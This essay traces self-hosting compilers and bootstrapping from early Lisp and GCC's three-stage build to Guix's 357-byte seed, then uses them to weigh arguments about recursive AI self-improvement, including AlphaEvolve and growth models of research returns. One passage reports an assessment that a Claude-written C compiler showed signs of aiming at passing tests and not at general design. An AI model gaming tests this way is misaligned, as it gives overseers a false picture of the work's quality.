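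Timothy Hart and Michael Levin, also at MIT, had written another Lisp compiler in Lisp by 1962. A compiler written in the language it compiles is called self-hosting. It is not obvious how such a compiler can start, because the processor cannot run it until something has translated it.

Programmers use a T-diagram to keep track of the languages involved. The left arm of the T gives the source language, from which the compiler translates. The right arm gives the target language, into which it translates. The foot gives the language of implementation, in which the compiler itself is written. When Hart and Levin had finished writing, they had this:

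```
+-------------------------+
|  Lisp  ->  machine code |
+--------+       +--------+
         |  Lisp |
         +-------+
```

A processor can run a T directly only if its foot is machine code. Compiling a compiler changes its foot but not its arms. To change the foot of this T from Lisp to machine code, Hart and Levin needed a program that could translate Lisp into machine code and was already in machine code itself, which was what they were trying to make. The first translator for a new language therefore has to be made another way. Someone can translate the compiler by hand, write a simpler version in another language, or use a different computer that already has a compiler.

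Hart and Levin used an interpreter, a program that runs source code directly instead of first translating it into machine code. In the *LISP 1.5 Programmer's Manual*, Levin (1962) credits the interpreter to Stephen Russell and Daniel Edwards. Hart and Levin used it to run their new compiler on the compiler's own source code, which produced a compiler in machine code. They had to run the slow, interpreted version only once, and they expected compiled programs to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones.

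According to a memo that Olsen quotes in *The First Lisp Compiler*, a Lisp compiler was the first to compile itself "by being executed interpretively". Olsen notes that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE compiler might have a rival claim. The idea of writing a compiler in its own language is older, since Backus credits Corrado Böhm with describing such a compiler in 1954.

### Compiling a compiler three times

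Suppose that a team has an old compiler whose output runs slowly. The team writes the source code of a new optimising compiler, which does extra work to produce programs that run four times as fast. The old compiler compiles this source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source code again. Ted Chiang uses a similar example in his argument against self-improving AI. With made-up times, three passes might go as follows:

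| Compiler in use | Time to compile the new compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old compiler | 5 minutes | Stage 1, which runs slowly but produces fast code |
| Stage 1 | 40 minutes | Stage 2, which runs fast and produces fast code |
| Stage 2 | 10 minutes | Stage 3, which is identical to stage 2 |

A compiler's speed depends partly on the compiler that translated it, but the code it produces depends on its own source code. Stage 1 is slow because the old compiler produced its instructions. It still follows the new source code, so it produces fast instructions for stage 2, which can finish a job in 10 minutes that took 40 minutes with stage 1.

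The third pass brings no such gain. Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source code, so they translate any program in exactly the same way, though at different speeds. Stage 1 produced stage 2 from the new compiler's source code, so stage 2 must produce an identical copy of itself when it translates that code.

Let *F*(*X*) be the program that results when compiler *X* compiles the new source code. Then *F*(old compiler) = stage 1, *F*(stage 1) = stage 2 and *F*(stage 2) = stage 2. Stage 2 is a fixed point, a state that the process reproduces unchanged. After a thousand more passes, the compiler would still take 10 minutes to compile itself. To make it faster, somebody has to improve the source code, for example by adding a better optimisation.

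The argument assumes that the compilers work correctly and that their output depends only on their input and not, say, on the time of day. Programmers can therefore use the fixed point to look for bugs. GCC, the GNU project's collection of compilers, builds itself in three stages by default when it will run on the same type of machine that is building it. GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains that the last two stages should match, because a compiler should produce the same output however it was compiled. Stages 1 and 2 usually differ even if nothing is wrong, since different compilers produced them. GCC's installation guide warns that a difference between stages 2 and 3 normally means stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug. A match is good evidence that the compiler is correct but not proof, because every stage can reproduce the same flaw, as Thompson showed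 when he hid one in a C compiler.

GCC can sometimes gain further speed from the same source code by using new information about how that code runs. In one version of the build, it counts how often each part of its own code runs during a trial compilation, then uses these counts to recompile itself. In experiments with GCC 3.3, the resulting compiler compiled C programs about 7% faster.

### From 357 bytes to GCC

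Once version 10 of a self-hosting compiler can build version 11, few people need version 1, and eventually nobody may remember how to rebuild the series from the beginning. GCC became harder to rebuild from the beginning in 2013, when version 4.8.0 began to require a C++ compiler. In the early 1990s, programmers had worked out much of the method for building the GNU tools from source, but Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes much of that practice as forgotten.

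The Guix project builds and distributes free software, including a complete operating system. Its builds originally started from about 250 MiB of ready-made programs. Its developers had reduced this to about 60 MiB by 2020, which is still far too much machine code for a person to check by hand. In January 2021, Nieuwenhuizen announced in *wip-full-source-bootstrap* a first working version of a build that started from a 357-byte program. Guix adopted the method in 2023, and more than 22,000 packages now trace back to that program.

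The small program, hex0, comes from a project called stage0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal (base-16) digits and turns each pair into one byte. For example, 58 becomes 01011000, an instruction that fetches a value from memory. It skips comments, so the programmer can write next to each pair what it does. The source code of hex0 is the program's own bytes written out in this form, so hex0 can build itself, and a patient person could check it digit by digit. This is why Guix counts the 357-byte program as source code.

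From there, the build runs through a long series of tools. The main ones are:

| Tool | What it translates | Main author |
|---|---|---|
| hex0, hex1, hex2 | Hexadecimal digits, later with names for addresses | Jeremiah Orians |
| M0 | Assembly language | Jeremiah Orians |
| cc_x86, M2-Planet | Small subsets of C | Jeremiah Orians |
| Mes | Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and a larger part of C | Jan Nieuwenhuizen |
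| TinyCC | Most of C | Fabrice Bellard |
| GCC | C, C++ and other languages | Richard Stallman and many others |

M2-Planet can build Mes because the Scheme interpreter in Mes is only about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes also includes a C compiler written in Scheme, which can build TinyCC. Next comes GCC 2.95.3, an old version that needs only a C compiler, and later GCC 4.9.4. The computer does all of the translating, but many people designed the programs and wrote their source code over several decades. Some of them had much better tools than the ones that now come before their programs in the series.

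On ordinary PC processors, this chain of compilers starts from a 357-byte translator, but the build also uses other programs. In 2023, Guix still needed a ready-made program of about 25 MiB to direct the first steps, and its developers had not yet dealt with the Linux kernel. However, they had shown that a modern compiler can be built up from a translator small enough to read in one sitting, provided that people have written all the source code for the steps in between.

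### Two kinds of bootstrapping

"Bootstrapping" can mean that people use the tool they have to write the source code of a better one, as in the steps from Wheeler's initial orders to FORTRAN and from hex0 to GCC. It can also mean self-compilation, in which a compiler translates its own source code, as in GCC's three-stage build. The first process can continue for as long as people can write better tools, but self-compilation from unchanged source code normally reaches a fixed point after a pass or two.

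At Bell Labs, Doug McIlroy wrote TMG, a language for writing compilers, first in assembly language and then, as Ritchie recalled in *bringing up the fist C compiler* (2002), in TMG itself. Thompson used TMG to write a compiler for a new language called B, and then rewrote that compiler in B. The machine had very little memory. Ritchie wrote, in a passage Brinkhoff quotes, that each new language feature made the compiler so large that it barely fitted, and that Thompson would then shrink it again by rewriting it to use the feature. Ritchie later extended B into C, the language GCC was first written in.

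## What the compiler comparison shows about AI

People who expect AI to improve itself and people who doubt it cite different parts of the history of compilers. Those who expect it can point to how programmers, starting from machine code, built a series of ever better tools. Ted Chiang, who doubts it, points to the compiler that compiles itself and then stops improving.

### The argument from a series of tools

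Wheeler could write a 31-instruction assembler in numeric codes, though nobody could have written GCC that way. Each later programmer only had to take the next step with the tools available, so no one in 1949 needed to know what a modern compiler would look like. If AI works the same way, researchers don't need to know how to build the last system in the series, only how to build one that helps them build a slightly better one.

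Douglas Engelbart, an engineer known for the computer mouse and early work on hypertext, had a plan of this kind. He wanted a team to build computer tools and use them to build better ones, though his aim was to make people more capable, not to have machines design machines. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, disagreed about how far such plans can go. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, and he asked why Engelbart had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, answered that Engelbart's inventions did not speed up his own engineering enough for him to produce further inventions faster.

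Chiang also accepts that tools help people make better tools. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he gives Arabic numerals and calculus as examples of "cognitive tools". Someone who multiplies with Arabic numerals is no smarter than someone who uses Roman ones, just as a person with a wrench is no stronger than a person with pliers, but the better tool makes new work possible. He thinks recursive self-improvement does happen this way in human civilisation as a whole, but he doubts that a single program could do it for itself.

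### The compiler that stops improving

Chiang considers compilers a useful precedent for AI because they are programs that generate other programs, often to make them more efficient. He bases his argument on what happens when a compiler compiles itself. Recompiling a new optimising compiler with itself produces a faster program, which he calls CompilerTwo, but every further pass only makes another copy of CompilerTwo. Optimising compilers have improved greatly since the 1960s, and Chiang credits all of that progress to human programmers.

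Chiang's other argument from compilers is about generality. Halide is a programming language used only for image processing. Its compiler can match or beat handwritten code because it is built for one narrow kind of program, but it can't compile itself because nobody can write a compiler in Halide. Programmers can write compilers in general-purpose languages, but those compilers have trouble matching a human expert's machine code. Chiang expects a similar trade-off in AI, where a program that only plays chess is much easier to improve than one that has to cope with anything. He wrote that an intelligence explosion implies essentially no limit on improving the general kind, and he wanted better evidence for this than examples of specialised programs. He did not claim to have proved an explosion impossible.

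Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008. An optimising compiler makes a program faster without changing what the program does, so when it compiles itself, it gets faster but no better at optimising. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compared this to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. The man's income rises only once. To keep it growing, he would have to keep reinvesting the payments in more bonds.

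Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that searches for improvements until it runs out of time. Suppose the first search makes the compiler 20% faster. It can now do 20% more searching in the same time, and if the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, the next version will be 24% faster than the original. Later versions will be 24.8% faster, then 24.96%, and so on towards a limit of 25%. All the versions after the first add only five percentage points in total.

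This is a counterexample to the claim in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, that repeated small improvements are enough to produce a very large one. The claim is true if the gains stay the same size, but here each gain is a fifth of the last.

Chiang and Yudkowsky agree about what the compiler does but draw different conclusions from it. Chiang treats it as a precedent, so anyone who expects AI to do better has to explain why. Yudkowsky emphasizes that the compiler never gets better at finding improvements. An AI that improved its own research methods would not have this limitation. The example can't settle who is right about AI, because it only shows what happens when nobody changes the source code.

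### What programmers gained from better compilers

Programmers kept changing the source code and compilers kept improving, but the gains in program speed were surprisingly modest. In 1998, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting observed, partly as a joke, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles every 18 to 24 months. Over 25 years, a program would become about 2.6 times as fast at Proebsting's rate, while chip capacity would grow almost 6,000-fold even if it doubled only every 24 months.

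A blog post also titled *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) describes an informal test of versions of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, from 2010 and 2020. The author compiled a graphics library with both. Code from the newer version usually ran 10–20% faster, whereas Proebsting's law predicts about 50%. At the measured rate, speed would double in about 50 years. The newer version also took twice as long to compile the library. The author spent only an evening on the test, and programmers had already tuned the library carefully by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

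But the main benefit of compilers was programmer productivity, not program speed. Proebsting suggested that "programmer productivity is a more fruitful arena" for research. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) compares his law with another rule of thumb, that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. Over 18 years, productivity would grow eightfold while program speed would only double. Neither rule is precise, but the FORTRAN team's example, in which four hours of programming replaced an estimated three days, also suggests a large gain in productivity. That saving would have been very valuable even if the compiled program had run no faster than a handwritten one.

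Productivity also matters more than speed for building the next compiler, because faster code only saves compiler writers some waiting, while a better language saves them some of the work. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed judging how strongly a tool contributes to its own improvement by imagining that its makers had a much better version and asking how much faster they would make progress. He was responding to Tim Tyler, who argued that computers already improve themselves because engineers use them to design the next chips. Chips were then doubling in power every 18 months. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take perhaps 19 months if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years earlier, and 17 if they had computers from ten years later. Another commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link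 many old computers together, but he admitted that he didn't know how much computing the work needed.

### When the tool writes new source code

A compiler can't take over the work of the programmers who build it because it only translates the code they write, whereas a language model can write source code itself. For example, Google has used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on the software that trains the models inside AlphaEvolve.

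*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that revises programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each version. AlphaEvolve gives some earlier versions and their scores to Gemini, Google's family of language models, which generates changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs the new version, scores it and stores it in a database, from which it picks examples for the next round. Ashby described this kind of selection, but Gemini's guesses are much better than those a table of random numbers could provide. The models can also generate changes to their own instructions, and AlphaEvolve did worse in a test without this feature.

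In one task, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that does a heavily used calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers, during Gemini's training. It divides each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size, using half of the shapes that Google's engineers had collected from real use. The engineers then tested the rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel accounts for only about a twentieth of training time, judging from these figures.

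AlphaEvolve also improved code that a compiler had already optimised. Engineers don't usually edit such code, because compilers have optimised it so heavily, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The system sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that does one of the central calculations in a language model, by 32% for one widely used model. Human experts then confirmed that the new version was correct for all possible inputs.

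The system's first contribution to chip design was a small one, removing some unnecessary bits from a circuit, and Google's other design software found the same improvement independently. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's next generation of AI chips, and they had built one of its more counterintuitive circuits into the silicon. In two days, it had found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), while similar work had taken people months. It had also provided ideas for compiler optimisations that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. An AI was therefore doing some of the work that Chiang had credited entirely to human programmers.

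Google's use of Gemini to speed up Gemini's training is a feedback loop, but in 2025 it was weak. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that improvements took months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve. Suppose each round takes three months and cuts training time by another 1%. Halving the training time would then take 69 rounds, or about 17 years, which is close to the pace of Proebsting's law. This is only an illustration, since it counts a single kernel and assumes AlphaEvolve keeps finding gains of the same size.

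However, a compiler that becomes faster by compiling itself still finds the same optimisations, whereas AlphaEvolve found better programs when it had better language models. An AI researcher also runs on the hardware and software that it improves, while a human engineer's brain doesn't run on the chips that the engineer designs. Even so, a 1% saving in training time makes the next Gemini better at research only if Google uses the saved compute to improve that ability.

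### Where AI differs from a compiler

People supplied the new ideas throughout the history of compilers, but an AI can supply some of its own. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which was 56 years old. A C compiler that Claude wrote was less original. According to an assessment quoted by Simon Willison, it was "a competent textbook implementation" with signs that the AI had aimed at passing tests instead of designing for general use. The assessment's conclusion was that AI systems are very good at combining known techniques but struggle with the open-ended work that a production compiler requires. The assessment covers only one project, and newer models may do better. A series of tools can also improve a lot using known techniques.

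Another reason Chiang thought people would remain necessary is that innovation depends on many people building on one another's work. Only one person in several thousand can get a PhD in physics, so he suggested that a company might have to create several thousand AIs of human ability to get one that could do a physicist's work. But this assumes that AI talent is distributed like human talent. A company that has trained one model with a physicist's ability can run thousands of copies of it. The copies would probably share many blind spots, so they might still produce fewer new ideas than thousands of different physicists.

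A compiler also has a fixed specification, since it must turn each program into machine code that does what the source code describes. There is no such specification for a more intelligent AI, so an AI has much more room to improve than a compiler. But someone has to decide what counts as an improvement, which can be a lot of work even for a narrow problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

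Compiler writers can measure how fast a program runs and test whether it gives the right answers. AlphaEvolve succeeds on problems that are about as easy to check, and Novikov and colleagues say its main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. The rule for the matrix kernel only changed how the kernel divided up the work, so a bad rule could make the calculation slow but not wrong, whereas nobody can offer a similar guarantee for a whole new language model.

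The remaining difference is how much of the difficult work the tool can do. A compiler translates the program, but the programmer still has to decide what it should do. Language models can help with more than translation. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu quotes the programmer Michael Malis on just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it is running. Malis thinks they are rare because they used to be too hard to write, and that language models have made writing them much easier. Writing the code was the hard part there, but in AI research it may be harder to choose a good experiment or to get enough compute to run it. If so, faster coding will help less.

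### What the comparison leaves open

Some of Chiang's remarks about AI are out of date. He wrote in 2021 that AI programs were designed for very narrow purposes, such as answering *Jeopardy!* clues or playing a handful of similar games, but OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt almost any task set in words, the year before. The models inside Google's AlphaEvolve made progress on matrix multiplication, chip circuits and caches, though Google did not design them specifically for any of these. These general models also improved on a compiler's output, which is the kind of optimisation that Chiang thought required narrow, specialised knowledge.

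No one has shown that general ability can improve without limit, but an AI could have limits and still become far more capable than any person. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* points out that there is no particular reason for the limit to be close to the human level.

The history of compilers is good evidence that people can use a series of tools to build something they could never have built directly, but it doesn't show how quickly AI will improve. Compilers took about 18 years to double the speed of programs. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means that algorithmic progress halved it about every nine months. People in both fields used existing software to write better software, yet performance doubled more than twenty times as fast in AI. The pace depends on how much each improvement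 helps with the next, and on how much harder the next one is to find.

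## When gains compound and when they fade

In 2010, Chalmers filled in the steps that Good had left out between the first better machine and an intelligence explosion. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

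1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

By "soon" he meant within decades. He assumed that nothing would stop intelligent systems from using their abilities, as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building successors might. He thought unwillingness or deliberate prevention was most likely to stop the process.

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ depends on people building AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a person is still only as clever as that person. Machine learning seems extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm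 or train the system for longer. Chalmers added that a non-extendible method might still help people find an extendible one. For example, simulated brains on fast computers could do AI research.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Suppose that people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. According to the thesis, the best system that it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design, and therefore at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Its successor can repeat the step. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach AI++.

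The argument applies to any ability that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability, so intelligence need not be a single quantity. Programming is a plausible candidate. But an explosion in programming ability would matter much less outside programming if the resulting systems were no better at science, or at building systems that are.

### Chiang's plateau

Ted Chiang doubts that gains in intelligence compound this way. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he imagines a person with an IQ of 300. On Good's view, this person could raise someone else's IQ to 350, who could then raise another person's to 400, and so on. Chiang suggests that the person might only be able to raise others to 200. He says this would be an amazing accomplishment, but it would lead to a plateau, with many people at 200 and nobody above 300.

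The example shows that the process continues only if a system can build something more intelligent than itself, which even a very intelligent system may not be able to do. Chiang says that nobody has given a good reason to expect that someone with an IQ of 300 could do this, and that Good's argument depends heavily on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

Chalmers's reason was that small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design. He compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of comparable importance. This is fairly weak evidence, because Turing built on other people's work, and the computers of his time were not more intelligent than he was.

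But Chiang's plateau depends on people working alone. If innovation depends on many people, as he also argues, a city of people with IQs of 200 might discover how to reach an IQ of 350 even if one person with an IQ of 300 could not.

### Adding up the gains

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the self-improvement process. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

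Let *k* be the size of each generation's gain divided by the size of the one before. If the first gain is 10 points and *k* = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20 points. For any *k* between 0 and 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by 1 − *k*. At *k* = 1, every generation adds the same amount. Above 1, each generation adds more than the last.

| *k* | First four gains | Total after 10 generations | Total after 100 generations |
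|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 | 159 | about 1.4 million |

Chalmers's example used percentage gains, which multiply instead of adding, so the limit is about 21% above the starting point. That is too small to call an explosion, but fading gains can still add up to a large improvement. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is 0.99 times the one before (*k* = 0.99), the total gain approaches 1,000 points.

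*k* can also change. When a compiler recompiles itself from unchanged source code, *k* falls to zero once the compiler reaches its fixed point. *k* stayed at 0.2 for Yudkowsky's compiler that searches for its own improvements.

The value of *k* also depends on the scale. Suppose four successive systems score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a test. The gains double each time, so *k* = 2. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are now equal, so *k* = 1. Chalmers accepted that choosing a different scale could make his argument fail, so he limited it to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. For AI research, a more useful measure is how much research a system can do.

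### Reinvested thought

Like Turing, Yudkowsky (2013) made a comparison with nuclear piles. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he used the first pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to explain what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, and these let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much extra thinking the AI gets back from the thinking it invests.

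In the pile, *k* was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. As Fermi's team pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons, *k* rose, and the neutron level climbed and then levelled off after each pull. When *k* reached 1.0006, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the other neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So whether a chain reaction grows depends on *k*, but how fast it grows also depends on the delay between steps.

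Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. One is a "fizzle", which happens if *k* is well below 1. People who expect this often argue that each equal improvement takes exponentially more work, so ability grows only with the logarithm of effort. For example, suppose 1,000 units of work produce log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 units of ability. If the AI reinvests all of that ability as extra work, its ability rises only to log₂ 1,009.97 = 9.98, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

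If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth in a "combustion". According to Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson held roughly this view because he thought no single AI would contribute much compared with a whole economy. If *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, there is an explosion.

Yudkowsky thought the explosion was more likely, partly because an AI could use its discoveries to build itself a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do. He also argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each major step towards the human brain. These are reasons to expect AI progress to be faster than past economic growth, but they don't establish the value of *k*, and evolution may be a poor guide to engineering.

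Yudkowsky's evidence from chess supports both sides. For an unchanged chess program, exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains in playing strength. But better programs brought much larger gains. IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a computer about a fifth as fast. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law governs the returns to thought, and that researchers should model each kind of investment separately.

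### How long each doubling takes

Economists usually describe the returns to research with *r*, the number of times the level of AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If *A* is the level of software and *R* is cumulative research input, *A* is proportional to *R* to the power *r*.

Suppose AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and doubling the quality of the software increases research output as much as doubling the number of researchers. To double *A*, the AI has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast as during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

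The same result follows from growth rates. The percentage growth rate of *A* is *r* times that of *R*. Each month, the AI adds an amount of research proportional to *A*, so *R* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *A*/*R*. Since *R* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*), the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*). The exponent is negative if *r* is below 1, so the growth rate falls as the software improves. The rate stays constant if *r* is 1 and rises if *r* is above 1.

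If the first doubling takes 12 months and the software starts at level 1, the results are:

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months | Level after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 68 |

With *r* = 0.5, the level rises by 1 every year, to 2 after one year, 3 after two and 11 after ten. Growth slows, with yearly gains of 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, but the gains do not keep halving as they do with *k* = 0.5, so the level has no ceiling. The software would take 999 years to become 1,000 times as good, compared with about ten years with *r* = 1.

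With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. After 40 months, the software is about 1,800 times as good as at the start. It becomes a million times as good little more than a day before the level goes to infinity.

Yudkowsky discussed a more extreme version for computer chips. If human engineers double chip speeds every 18 months, engineers who run on the chips should need 18 months for the first doubling, then nine, then four and a half, and speed should become infinite after 36 months. This corresponds to an infinite *r*, because it assumes that each doubling takes no more research than the last. Real chips did get harder to improve, and Intel put in exponentially more researcher-hours to keep up the pace.

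Yudkowsky didn't trust the 36-month figure either, but he thought faster engineers should at least make faster progress. When he put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that improving chips might become harder at the same rate as the designers became more capable, which would mean *r* = 1. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. His objection is a fair one to assuming that progress will stay on its old trend, but it doesn't show that *r* is above 1.

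### Adding a ceiling

No software can become infinitely good, so *r* cannot stay at 2 forever. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a similar formula but adds a ceiling, and *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at that ceiling.

Suppose that *r* starts at 2 and the ceiling is 20 doublings away, at about a million times the starting level. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the doublings get shorter until the eleventh and twelfth, which take about five weeks each. By then *r* has fallen to 1, and progress begins to slow. The first 16 doublings make the software 65,000 times as good and take about four and a half years in total. The eighteenth takes more than a year and a half, and the last takes over a century. The ceiling prevents infinite growth, but it makes little difference to the early acceleration if it is far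 enough away.

The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. A thousand researchers working at once may duplicate experiments or have to wait for one another's results, so they achieve less in a month than one researcher would in a thousand months. This interference makes both acceleration and slowing more gradual. If it halves the exponent in the formula for doubling times, progress with *r* = 2 and no ceiling diverges after about 75 months instead of 41. The estimated range for *r*, 0.4 to 3.6, covers both slowing and accelerating progress.

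### When acceleration sustains itself

The condition that *r* is above 1 applies only if research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that algorithms become 1% more efficient while human labour and compute stay the same. Growth accelerates if the pace of improvement then rises by more than 1%, is exponential if it rises by exactly 1%, and slows if it rises by less.

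Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the effect through AI by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. If algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up research by 0.5%, then a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up research by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4% through AI.

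In the case of *r* = 2, a fixed team of human researchers has a total elasticity of 0.5, so they keep improving the software, but by a smaller percentage each year. If AI does the research and its labour grows in proportion to the software, the total rises by 1 to 1.5 and growth accelerates, even though *r* has not changed.

The loop may be weaker than this. If 1% better software raises total research effort by only 0.4%, perhaps because people still do much of the work, the relevant product is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows even though *r* is 2. Even if AI does all the research, progress won't accelerate if *r* is too low. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that today's loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

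Even a strong loop might produce only a "growth spurt". Suppose that half the compute in a training run goes to calculations that AI can make more efficient and half to calculations that it can't. If AI makes the first half 10 times as efficient, the whole run becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making the first half 100 times as efficient raises this only to 1.98, and no improvement to that half can raise it past 2. Some parts also have limited room to improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

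AI might also improve rapidly at finding better algorithms but not at most other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could happen because computers can check algorithms quickly, whereas many other tasks lack good data or clear tests. Chalmers raised this possibility about programming and science.

### Delays and losses between generations

In the model of *r*, every improvement immediately helps with the next, but an AI company first has to train the successor, test it and put it to work. With *r* = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months. If training and testing each new model also takes three months, the smooth curve becomes unrealistic well before it reaches infinity.

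*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes both this delay and losses along the way. AI-written code may fail its tests, a promising method may be unsafe to run, or a good result may never make it into the next model. Removing human help doesn't guarantee that these losses will be small, and a company can keep them small even when people check everything, if they work efficiently.

The model combines these effects in a reproduction number, which plays the same role as *k* in the nuclear pile. Suppose a small improvement in AI could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of this gain survives. The improvement also makes further progress 1% harder. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 1 = 1.5, so the improvement's effects grow from one development cycle to the next. If only 30% of the gain survived, the number would be 0.9 and the effects would fade.

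The delay limits how fast the effects can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, they can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) in a year, however much research the company does. With a delay of three months, the maximum is about 5. More researchers and computers can speed up progress, but at some point the company has to shorten the delay as well.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes simulations with a six-month delay and a limit on what the current approach to AI can achieve. In the table below, feedback strength is how much research productivity would rise with better AI if nothing were lost. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

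| Feedback strength | Years to get halfway to the limit | Years to get 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a feedback strength of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, so gains fade, yet AI still gets 80% of the way to the limit about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. With a strength of 3, the number rises a little above 1 and falls back before AI is halfway to the limit, but this brief period leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would have been. With a strength of 15, AI goes from 50% to 80% of the way to the limit in a little over five months, then slows as further progress becomes harder.

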